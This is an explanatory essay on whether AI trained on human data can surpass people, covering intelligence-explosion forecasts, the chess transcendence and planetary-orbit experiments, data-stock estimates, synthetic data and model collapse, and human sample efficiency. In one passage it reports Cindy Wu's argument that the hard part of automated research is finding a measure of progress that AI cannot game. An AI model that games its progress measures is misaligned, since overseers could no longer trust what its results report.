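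Some important algorithms would also be easy to overlook in small tests. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss breakthroughs that help only at large scale, such as the transformer. An automated researcher with a small budget for experiments might have tried the transformer and abandoned it.

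### Is the handicap constant?

Davidson's claim that progress will keep accelerating depends on the handicap being about the same at every step. Suppose that, with no shortage of human data, the first big improvement would take 12 months, the next 8, and the one after that a little over 5. The table shows how these invented figures change if every step takes 50% longer, and if the handicap also grows by 50% from each step to the next.

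| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Constant handicap | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Growing handicap | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

Each step still takes two-thirds as long as the one before when the handicap is constant, but the growing handicap eliminates this acceleration. In general, if each step would otherwise take r times as long as the previous one, and the handicap grows by a factor of g per step, each step takes r × g times as long. Progress accelerates only while r × g is less than 1. Davidson assumes that g is about 1.

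He reasons that every new paradigm arrives without a human literature, so the next one should be about as hard to master as the last. That seems too simple, because an early invention might resemble techniques that people have written about, while a later one might depend on several ideas that only AI had described. Scoring may also get harder as AI moves further beyond human judges. But AI would get better at learning from little data, and Davidson expects the paradigm tax to disappear once it learns well enough. So g could be above or below 1, and it could change over time.

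How much this matters depends on r. If each step would otherwise take half as long as the last, acceleration could continue despite a handicap that grew by 50% per step. If each would take 95% as long, even 6% growth would end the acceleration. Davidson notes that in many areas data is already close to the human ceiling, and he finds it plausible that software progress there hasn't slowed. If so, the handicap is small near the ceiling, though it might still grow at levels far above the ceiling.

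Fixed compute could also raise r. In September 2026, Davidson wrote that algorithms which work better at larger scale could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion, because compute grows slowly during one. He classed this as a shortage of compute, not data. In November, Davidson (2026) concluded in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect was probably small. That conclusion depends on how AI companies measure algorithmic progress. He had to guess that they do so every few months, and he asked them to publish the data that would settle it.

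### Why Patel changed his mind

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast published Patel's essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.) In the subtitle he called continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, "a huge bottleneck". Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects superintelligence soon after that, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

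He was impressed by signs that AI was already speeding up research inside AI companies, but even more by its success in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves theorems without showing much ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding and ideas it brings, while AI companies will use a faster training recipe even if nobody can explain why it works.

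He also thinks AI is already good at two things that are useful in AI research, persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, and Patel notes that many researchers had already seen the promise of attention, the mechanism at its core.

Patel still thinks data matters. In small-scale experiments, Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that better data had contributed more to pretraining efficiency than better models had. But when Patel answered his critics later in November, he said these improvements came mainly from better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers work on without expertise in any other field. If AI takes over AI research, it takes over that work too. This is a good reply for pretraining,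 but it doesn't address the expert demonstrations he had stressed in June.

One of those critics, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part is finding a measure of progress that AI can't game. Patel suggests several, including prediction error on unseen text, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. The last test resembles the thought experiment behind the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues think a model would very probably fail it, but Patel wants to use it as a target. Researchers can't use a test that every current model fails to find out which of two algorithms is slightly better, so they would have to rely mostly on the easier measures at first.

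Patel concedes that today's models are narrow, since they can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. But he says GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and he expects automated research to produce that much progress in one year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research isn't evidence about the step from superhuman AI research to superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often grant that AI will become superhuman at AI research, but think the next step requires data from other fields. Tadepalli finds this plausible but isn't sure. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to surpass people at the engineering behind AI research within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't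 make models "dramatically different in nature".

The researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil takes a very fast transition seriously, but his median date for full automation is 2040, so he expects that it will probably take much longer.

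## Whether a model trained on human work can surpass it

Both camps mostly accept that AI won't get far beyond people just by imitating them. People often overstate this by saying that a model can never exceed its data.

The simplest case is a model that learns only by predicting human text, without reinforcement learning or tools, because it isolates what human text alone can teach.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

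*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One example is a list of numbers followed by their prime factors. Someone can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that processes the line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With primes a thousand digits long, the line is still easy to write, but no practical method could predict the factors.

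Predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Scientists who write up an experiment record what happened, while a model has to predict the result before reading it. Online text also includes chess games between programs that beat every human, and predicting their moves well requires chess skill at that level.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name when it is revealed near the end of a murder mystery, a model must work it out from the clues. The author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, without ever having to work out who did it.

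One experiment tested a small version of this situation. A program generated a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, then used the table to produce a sequence. A language model received the sequence and only part of the table. The program could look up every probability, but the model had to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. It learned to do this about as well as theory allows, although the program that produced its data contained no method for estimating probabilities.

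A harder version hid some of the starting information behind a calculation that is difficult to reverse. The model could still learn to predict the output, but the compute it needed grew exponentially with the amount hidden. So an ability that a text's author lacked can improve a model's predictions of that text but take too much compute to learn. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay similarly objected that although training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, this doesn't show how far any real model will get.

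### Brahe's journal

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the superintelligence website If Anyone Builds It, gives a more natural example. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws behind their motion. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to show that planets move in ellipses, which helped lead to Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation.

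A model trained only on texts from before 1602 could be asked to predict each new entry in Brahe's journal. It would make smaller errors if it could tell where Mars would be, including when Mars would seem to move backwards across the sky. Training would therefore strengthen any part of the model that captured how planets move. Brahe couldn't have taught it that, but it could learn from the positions he observed and recorded.

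In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planets' positions in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further on the gravitational forces acting on the planets, which a model that had learned Newton's laws should have picked up easily. Instead it predicted the forces badly. The formulas that best fitted its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and they varied with the part of the data used to find them.

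The model learned to predict orbits without learning what causes them. That would be enough to fill in Brahe's journal, but it didn't help the model answer a new question about the same planets.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the model began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, and it developed an internal representation of the forces.

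This result supports the engineering side, because a change in design, with the same kind of data, determined whether the model learned Kepler's laws or Newton's. But the restriction was also a hint from people who knew Newton's theory, in which the next position follows from the last two if the time steps are short. Researchers looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose, though they could try many.

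### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also outperform the people it learned from without understanding anything they didn't, because different people make different mistakes. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is independently right 70% of the time. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

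If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than asking one judge.

Whether a language model gets this benefit depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how it picks from the possible next tokens after giving each one a probability. At a temperature of 1, it picks each token with the probability it gave that token. A model that had learned from the three judges would then in effect copy one of them at random, and it would be right 70% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it would almost always pick the most likely token, which amounts to taking a vote among the judges.

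Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transcendence*. Suppose all the experts answer the same kinds of question and contribute equally to the data. A model that perfectly imitates the mixture of their answers will score exactly the experts' average, so it can't beat the best expert. A model can get past this imitation ceiling by lowering the temperature, which makes it favor the most common answers, provided that those answers are better than the best expert's.

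Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using a collection of about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained three small transformers on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish.

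At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. Lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions and very little in most, as you would expect if weak players mostly play sensibly but occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player.

The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because its data was less diverse, and they found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Most 1500-rated players lack the skill needed to close that gap, so a vote among them can't supply it.

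New Lichess players start with a rating of 1500, so the experiment did not come close to superhuman chess. Zhang and colleagues warn that it provides no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts cannot.

### Combining what different people know

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues studied what else a model can gain from having many teachers. They invented a large collection of facts about fictional people and places, so the models couldn't have seen them before. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs to train the models.

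When the experts' mistakes were independent, averaging worked even with very poor experts. A model that learned from 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This doesn't contradict the example with the 40% judges, because these questions had many possible answers. About 20 experts agreed on the right one, while the other 80 split their votes among the wrong ones.

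Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tested models trained on writing by specialists. Even when each specialist knew only 1% of the facts, a model could answer almost every question if there were enough specialists and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell when they wrote more about other subjects. Combining specialists' knowledge in this way is how a single chatbot can be good at both cryptography and international law.

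One test required combining facts from two specialists. For example, one expert might know which country a painter came from and another might know that country's capital, but no expert knew the capital of the painter's country. The model had learned nearly all of the separate facts, yet it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its score rose to over 60% when it first wrote down the connecting fact, such as the painter's country.

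These were small models, with at most about a billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. But some people hope that AI will make discoveries by connecting facts from distant fields, and these results show that a model can know two facts without connecting them. To connect them, the models needed more computation while answering, not more facts. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call "skill discovery", so their model only had to combine things that people already knew.

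### Learning from measurements

Weather records are a modern equivalent of Brahe's journal. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that predicts the path, strength and size of hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. On average, its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that previously took about a decade. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica.

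The model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It learned from what the weather did next, so it could improve on any forecaster whose predictions were wrong. If it had learned to imitate forecasters, their skill would have limited it, as the chess players' skill limited Zhang's models.

People helped produce the records used to train AI cyclone models. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, explain that the main atmospheric dataset is a reconstruction that combines observations with forecasts from a physics-based model. The storm records are weather agencies' best estimates of each storm's position and strength. Errors in those estimates could carry over into the model. But an agency reviewing a past storm has far more information than a forecaster had three days before it, so even imperfect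 records can teach a model to beat the forecasts.

Averaging contributes here too. The model produces many possible futures for each storm, and Alet and colleagues note that their average has an advantage over a physics model that runs only once. Averaging doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the model also predicted storm positions better than the European weather centre's system, which produces many possible futures too.

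The model predicts a storm's strength from a grid with points 28 kilometres apart, though forecasters had thought this required very fine detail. DeepMind says the result surprised scientists, who don't yet fully understand why the model works. As with the simulated planets, a model can predict very well without anyone knowing whether it has learned the underlying physics.

The hurricane model is superhuman in only one narrow field and, unlike most human work, that field has decades of recorded outcomes.

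### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a formal case for a ceiling. They argue that a language model can't reliably do a task if any of these conditions holds:

1. The answer lies outside the "convex hull" of the training data, which means that no weighted average of training examples could produce it.
2. The task requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data don't capture.
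3. The task depends on information that appeared only after the training data ended.

They tested this with a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model, now about a generation old, to write programs that would generate realistic measurements, and compared the results with real ones. Real instruments measure voltage and current separately, each with its own noise, so the readings never fit Ohm's law perfectly. The generated readings fitted it almost exactly, because the program had calculated one quantity from the other. Even when they gave the model the full experimental procedure, all the voltages it produced were too low to show the diodes' main effect.

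A careful engineer would have avoided at least one of these mistakes, the one about noise. But the model had to invent measurements without access to the equipment, and a physicist in the same position couldn't have known the exact noise of a particular sensor either. One model's failure on one circuit is also weak evidence for a limit on all language models.

The first condition is too strict. When data has hundreds of dimensions, as a language model's internal representations do, even an ordinary new example almost always falls outside the convex hull of the old ones. If models couldn't handle such examples, they would fail at most of what they already do. The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the dispute is about which kinds of reasoning a model can learn from correlations. In the experiment with the hidden table, a model learned through prediction a method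 of inference that its data source never used.

The third condition holds for a model on its own, but it applies equally to people, who can't report the result of an experiment that hasn't happened. People get the result by doing the experiment, and AI systems increasingly can too. A system that searches the web can find information newer than its training data. One that runs a simulator can get results that no training example contained, and one that receives feedback from experiments can test what causes what.

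Kimuya and colleagues accept most of this. They say simulators, causal models and continual learning could take AI past the horizon, though they would no longer call the result a pure language model. Their ceiling therefore applies only to a model that has stopped learning and has no access to anything outside itself, which is a much narrower claim than a limit on AI. Companies already sell systems with search and simulation tools.

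### What "cannot exceed its data" gets right and wrong

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, gives the claim better support. It says that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where W is some fact about the world, X is the training data, and Y is anything calculated from the data, such as a model or its answers. I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem means that no amount of processing can make the data more informative about the world than it already was. If a chip factory has never recorded its machine settings, and nothing else reveals them, a model can't recover them by thinking harder about the rest of the internet.

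The theorem limits a model to what its data implies, which can be far more than the people who produced the data knew. Finzi and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to work out those implications. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so by this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing from playing itself. Likewise, a proof of a conjecture adds no information to the axioms. People still want the strategy and the proof even when they already have the rules and the axioms.

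That is also why synthetic data can be useful without containing new facts about the world. But calculation doesn't always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict patterns generated by three simple rules. The first rule produced a repetitive pattern that a model learned almost at once. The second produced output so close to random that the model learned nothing, however long it trained. The third produced a mix of order and disorder, and the model kept finding more structure as it used more compute.

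A model can surpass the people who wrote its training data by solving problems they only described, combining what different authors knew, and learning from measurements that nobody had managed to explain. It still cannot learn facts that the data has no bearing on, or avoid mistakes that nearly everyone makes and nothing in the data corrects.

However, none of these experiments shows that a model can far surpass the best humans by learning only to predict human work. The chess models surpassed weak players but reached only an ordinary level, and the hurricane model learned from nature. The imitation ceiling is not a universal law, but it might still hold in practice if the best human work is too scarce or if extracting its deeper implications takes too much compute.

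## How much human text is left, and how efficiently models use it

If there is too little of the best human work, models may not get far beyond people by learning from it. Whether there is enough depends on how much text exists and how much a model learns from each page. A training method that needed a tenth as much text would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in the supply.

### Counting the text

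The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which was heavily revised in 2024. The 2022 version counted roughly 9 trillion words of high-quality text, according to Understanding AI. It predicted that developers would use up this text by 2024. The supply looked larger after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than hand-picked collections of books and papers, and that developers could train a model on the same text several times without much harm.

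For the revision, Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they put the total at 510 trillion, with a 95% confidence interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

*Will we run out of data?* estimates that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, and that training on it repeatedly could make it worth up to five times as much text. If a fifth is good enough and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens of web text are worth about 300 trillion. That is the central estimate in Epoch AI's summary of the paper, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

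The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of how much compute developers would have. Their median forecast was that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. This would happen sooner if developers kept training small models on extra text, as Meta did with Llama 3.

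The forecast doesn't depend much on the size of the stock. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the supply delays the shortage by less than ten months, and a tenfold error moves the date by about two and a half years. This is why Villalobos and colleagues thought that adding social media posts and private messages, perhaps two quadrillion tokens, would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

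### The forecast in late 2026

The first year of the forecast range is almost over. A training set of 10 trillion tokens in 2024, growing 2.4-fold a year, would have reached 58 trillion in 2026, but the developers who publish their figures use less. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3 at 36 trillion tokens in April 2025. More than a year later, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a collection of over 32 trillion tokens, and the larger of its two models was trained on 33 trillion. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* gives 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, another leading Chinese model.

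So the largest published training sets are about a tenth of Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens. But that estimate counts each good page about three times. On the same middle assumptions, there are only about 100 trillion tokens of unique good text. DeepSeek has trained on the equivalent of a third of that, using nearly all of its data just once.

It isn't clear why published training sets have stopped growing. The remaining web text may not be worth training on, which would fit DeepSeek's emphasis on scientific papers and technical reports. Or developers may get more from spending their extra compute on reinforcement learning. The leading American companies rarely publish their figures, so their training sets may still be growing. Epoch AI's list has one far larger entry, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That entry is a poor guide to the trend, because the list gives only 23 trillion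 for the smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

If training sets stay near their present size, no run will use the whole stock of human text by 2028. That would be much less reassuring if developers had run out of text worth training on than if they had found better uses for their compute.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended the scaling law to text that a model reads more than once. Their formula converts repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

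D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(P − 1)/R))

U is the number of different tokens, P is the number of passes through them, and R is a constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. As P grows, the exponential term approaches zero, so repetition can never make the text worth more than 1 + R times its original size (*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, 2025).

Villalobos and colleagues report that training on the same text repeatedly can be worth at most between 3 and 15 times as much as training on it once. If the limit is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, which is nearly as good as fresh text. Fifteen passes are worth just under 10 times as much, and forty about 14 times. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding computer code to the training text could stretch the supply by another factor of two.

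In practice, too much repetition makes a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained small models on just 200 million tokens. After too many passes, a model with 300 million parameters overfitted: it learned the quirks of those particular documents and got worse at predicting new ones. The formula can't show this, because it always predicts at least a small gain from more passes. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about the problem and excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

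### Spending more compute on each token

Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. This matters because compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows about 3%.

Making the model larger didn't help much at first, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Increasing weight decay, a standard setting that discourages overfitting by keeping the parameters small, let larger models keep improving. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount.

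Training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions helped even more. Three small models together beat the best score that Kim and colleagues predicted for a single model of unlimited size. They estimated that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match all the improvements combined, even with unlimited compute. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit, so nobody has to run all eight afterwards.

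DeepSeek's collection is about 160,000 times larger than the one in these experiments. Kim and colleagues found similar savings on somewhat larger collections and expect the savings to persist, but that is a long way to extrapolate.

They reduced the data needed even further when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion, which they describe as a 17.5-fold improvement. This result is more relevant to the argument that human data is the limit, because the worst shortages are of specialised material. An improvement of that size could make a small collection of expert work useful.

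### Synthetic text and model collapse

Developers can also have models write more training text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes a method that Yang and colleagues published in 2025. They found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to write one document of each pair after reading the other. Then they had it write new documents and added these to the training text. Models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters trained this way got up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given.

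Ordinary training treats each document separately, so it makes little use of cases where two documents express the same idea. Writing one document from the other makes that connection explicit.

The main danger of synthetic text is model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' output gradually lose the variety and accuracy of human writing. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues, who described how this happens. A simple example shows the mechanism:

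1. A model learns from 1,000 human documents, one of which mentions a rare fact.
2. It writes 1,000 documents of its own. Each has a one in 1,000 chance of mentioning the fact, so the model has copied the human rate perfectly.
3. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.
4. The next model learns only from those documents. If the fact is missing, neither that model nor any later one can recover it.
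5. If the fact has survived, it runs a similar risk in the next round.

The chance that the fact has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Common facts are unlikely to disappear, so each generation's writing becomes more typical than the last. Real models also make mistakes, and later models learn from them. Lowering the temperature helped the chess models by removing unusual blunders, but here it would speed up collapse because it would also remove rare facts.

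Most of this damage occurs only if developers throw the human documents away. Villalobos and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, for the finding that mixing human and synthetic data reduces the problem. In the example, if developers keep the original 1,000 documents and add each new batch to them, the rare fact can't disappear.

Keeping all earlier data also limits how far the random errors can grow. Suppose each round of copying adds an error with variance v to how often a fact appears. If each batch replaces the last, the total variance after ten rounds is roughly 10v. If developers keep every batch, the first synthetic batch is half of the total data, so it adds only v/4. The second is a third of the total and adds v/9, the third adds v/16, and so on. The sum never exceeds 0.65v, however many rounds there are.

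Keeping the original data is less effective against systematic errors, such as a false belief that every model states slightly more often than its training text did. If each model adds the same amount of bias, ten rounds of replacing the data produce ten times that amount, while ten rounds of adding to it produce about twice that amount. Because the error still grows, someone eventually has to check the text against something other than a model.

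Developers in 2026 filter out synthetic text that gets into their web data by accident, but they also add synthetic text on purpose. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by 2024, and some of what models write ends up on the web. *DeepSeek-V4* describes filters that remove mass-produced, automatically generated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, describes adding new synthetic text, some of it written by stronger models.

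A model doesn't always need a stronger model to learn from. When Kim and colleagues trained a model to imitate another of the same size and design, they were surprised to find that the student predicted text better than its teacher. Training on a model's output therefore doesn't always make the results worse, but doing it repeatedly without fresh data or good selection risks collapse.

### A person's 200 million words

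People learn from far fewer words than models do. In the June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. A person is awake for roughly 105,000 hours in their first 18 years, so the total by adulthood is around 200 million words. He estimated that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

His gap of nearly a millionfold requires a training set of about 200 trillion tokens, well above the published figures. With DeepSeek's 33 trillion, the gap is still about 165,000-fold.

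But this ratio compares how much text a model was trained on with how much a person has read, not how much each needs to reach the same level of skill. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens can use more languages and answer questions on more subjects than any 18-year-old. Developers could have stopped training much earlier if they had wanted only a school leaver's general knowledge.

The experiments by Kim and colleagues come closer to a fair test, because their 200 million tokens happen to match Patel's estimate for a person. With unlimited compute, their best recipe would do about as well as the ordinary one does with a billion tokens. They tested their models on simple questions about everyday physics and school science, which suit models this small. Today's methods don't produce anything like an educated adult from the amount of text a person takes in.

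### Would a bigger brain explain it?

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps models would learn as efficiently as people if they were big enough. Patel estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), compared with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model.

Patel uses the 2022 scaling law to argue against this. In that law, a model's loss includes one penalty for its finite size and another for its limited data. A model of unlimited size would have no size penalty, so its data penalty could be as large as the original model's two penalties combined and its loss would still be the same.

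For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalties for limited size and limited data are 0.083 and 0.163, which add up to 0.247 before rounding. Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.247 gives about 320 billion tokens. A model of unlimited size would therefore need 4.4 times less text to match Chinchilla. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fitted constants to A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The table shows the same calculation with these constants.

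| Constants | Size penalty | Data penalty | Text needed at unlimited size | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 320 billion tokens | 4.4-fold |
| Corrected, 2024 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 190 billion tokens | 7.4-fold |

Patel estimated a saving of about tenfold because he started from a model that balanced size and training text optimally for its compute. At that balance, the size penalty is b/a times the data penalty, so the saving is (1 + b/a)^(1/b). The saving is 8.5-fold with the original constants and 7.1-fold with the corrected ones, regardless of model size.

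The calculation also shows how far bigger models could postpone a shortage of text. If using a model of unlimited size is equivalent to having 8.5 times as much text, it gives the same benefit as about 70 times more compute in balanced training, where compute grows with the square of the amount of text. A similar calculation by Epoch AI found that the benefit levels off at the equivalent of about 100 times more compute.

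These savings fall far short of 165,000-fold. Even if the saving from unlimited model size multiplied fully with the 5.17-fold saving that Kim and colleagues found, the total would be under 50-fold. The LessWrong post suggests that the brain may have about 15 times as many connections as one of the largest models has parameters. According to the scaling law, making a model 15 times larger would reduce the data it needs only about fourfold.

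Increasing model size saves much more text when a model is small and trained on far more text than the balanced amount. Meta's smaller Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A model of unlimited size could match it with about 55 times less text under the original constants, or about 165 times less under the corrected ones. Some of the apparent inefficiency therefore comes from developers choosing smaller models because they are cheaper to run.

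Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. This seems right if the scaling law holds at such extremes, but researchers fitted it to models with at most about 16 billion parameters. The law also can't show how hard it would be to find a better learning method.

### The head start people have

Patel's other example is driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of experience, he says, self-driving companies have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

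The LessWrong post's author replies that most such comparisons are between people who already know a great deal and networks that start from nothing. A teenager in a driving lesson already understands roads, moving objects and what other people are likely to do. Hardware also explains part of the gap. Tesla's deployed computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, so the model in the car has to be small.

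In 2018, Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people learn a video game. They disguised familiar features, such as ladders and monsters, so that players could no longer guess what things did. With the main visual cues hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish a game that otherwise took less than two, and they explored almost at random. Most of the changes made little difference to an AI agent, which never had that knowledge.

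Evolution gives people some of their head start, but Patel points out that it can't have stored a trained network in our genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which hold less than a gigabyte of information, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning method, a useful brain structure, and drives such as curiosity.

Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that a compact head start of this kind can help a language model. Before training a model on language, they trained it on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules on a grid. The model had to work out each rule to predict what came next. It then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Starting with ordinary web text instead helped less, even with ten times as many tokens. The patterns contained no facts about the world, so the benefit seems to come from practice at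 finding rules. The benefit is small compared with the gap, though evolution had much longer to search for a good head start.

Another reply is that children learn from their senses as well as from words. The LessWrong post estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12, roughly 15 times the information in a large text collection. At the post's rate of 4 bits per token, that equals 600 trillion tokens. Patel puts all of a child's sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more because nobody knows how much of what the eye sends is redundant.

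Patel's argument about people born blind or deaf is stronger than his number. They are as intelligent as everyone else, so most of the extra data can't be what makes people learn so efficiently. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in a comment on the post and added that a fair comparison should also count the images that models train on.

### Learning within a prompt

A trained model has a head start too, which lets it learn some things very quickly. According to the LessWrong post, a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the instructions once. It learns these things from its prompt, without further training.

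Patel thinks this doesn't remove the problem, since AI companies still need hundreds of experts to teach a pretrained model one office skill. Both observations can be true, because a prompt is enough when the new task mostly recombines things the model can already do, but often not when the task needs an ability the model lacks. The number of jobs in each group matters more than the average.

Byrnes objects that a fair comparison would still leave a gap. He imagines giving a general learning algorithm 18 years of varied experience, including games, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. He argues that if any known algorithm could learn to drive this way, someone would have done it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. The post's author agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of one existing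 game-playing method, with about two years of real driving and some ordinary improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person.

That method, EfficientZero V2, learns a model of a game and uses it to plan and to reuse old experience. After the equivalent of two hours of play, its average score across 26 Atari games exceeded the human level. Results varied widely between games. It beat the human score in 15 of them, but in Private Eye, which requires long exploration for rare rewards, it scored 100, compared with a human score of about 70,000.

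### Which comparison to use

Whether imagined practice should count as data depends on the question being asked. Byrnes says that to understand AlphaZero, it matters that it played 40 million games, even if a later system could imagine most of its games instead of playing them. That makes sense if the question is how closely AI learning resembles the brain's. A company with few recordings of a job is more concerned with how many recordings it needs, and imagined practice uses compute, which the company can buy, without requiring more recordings.

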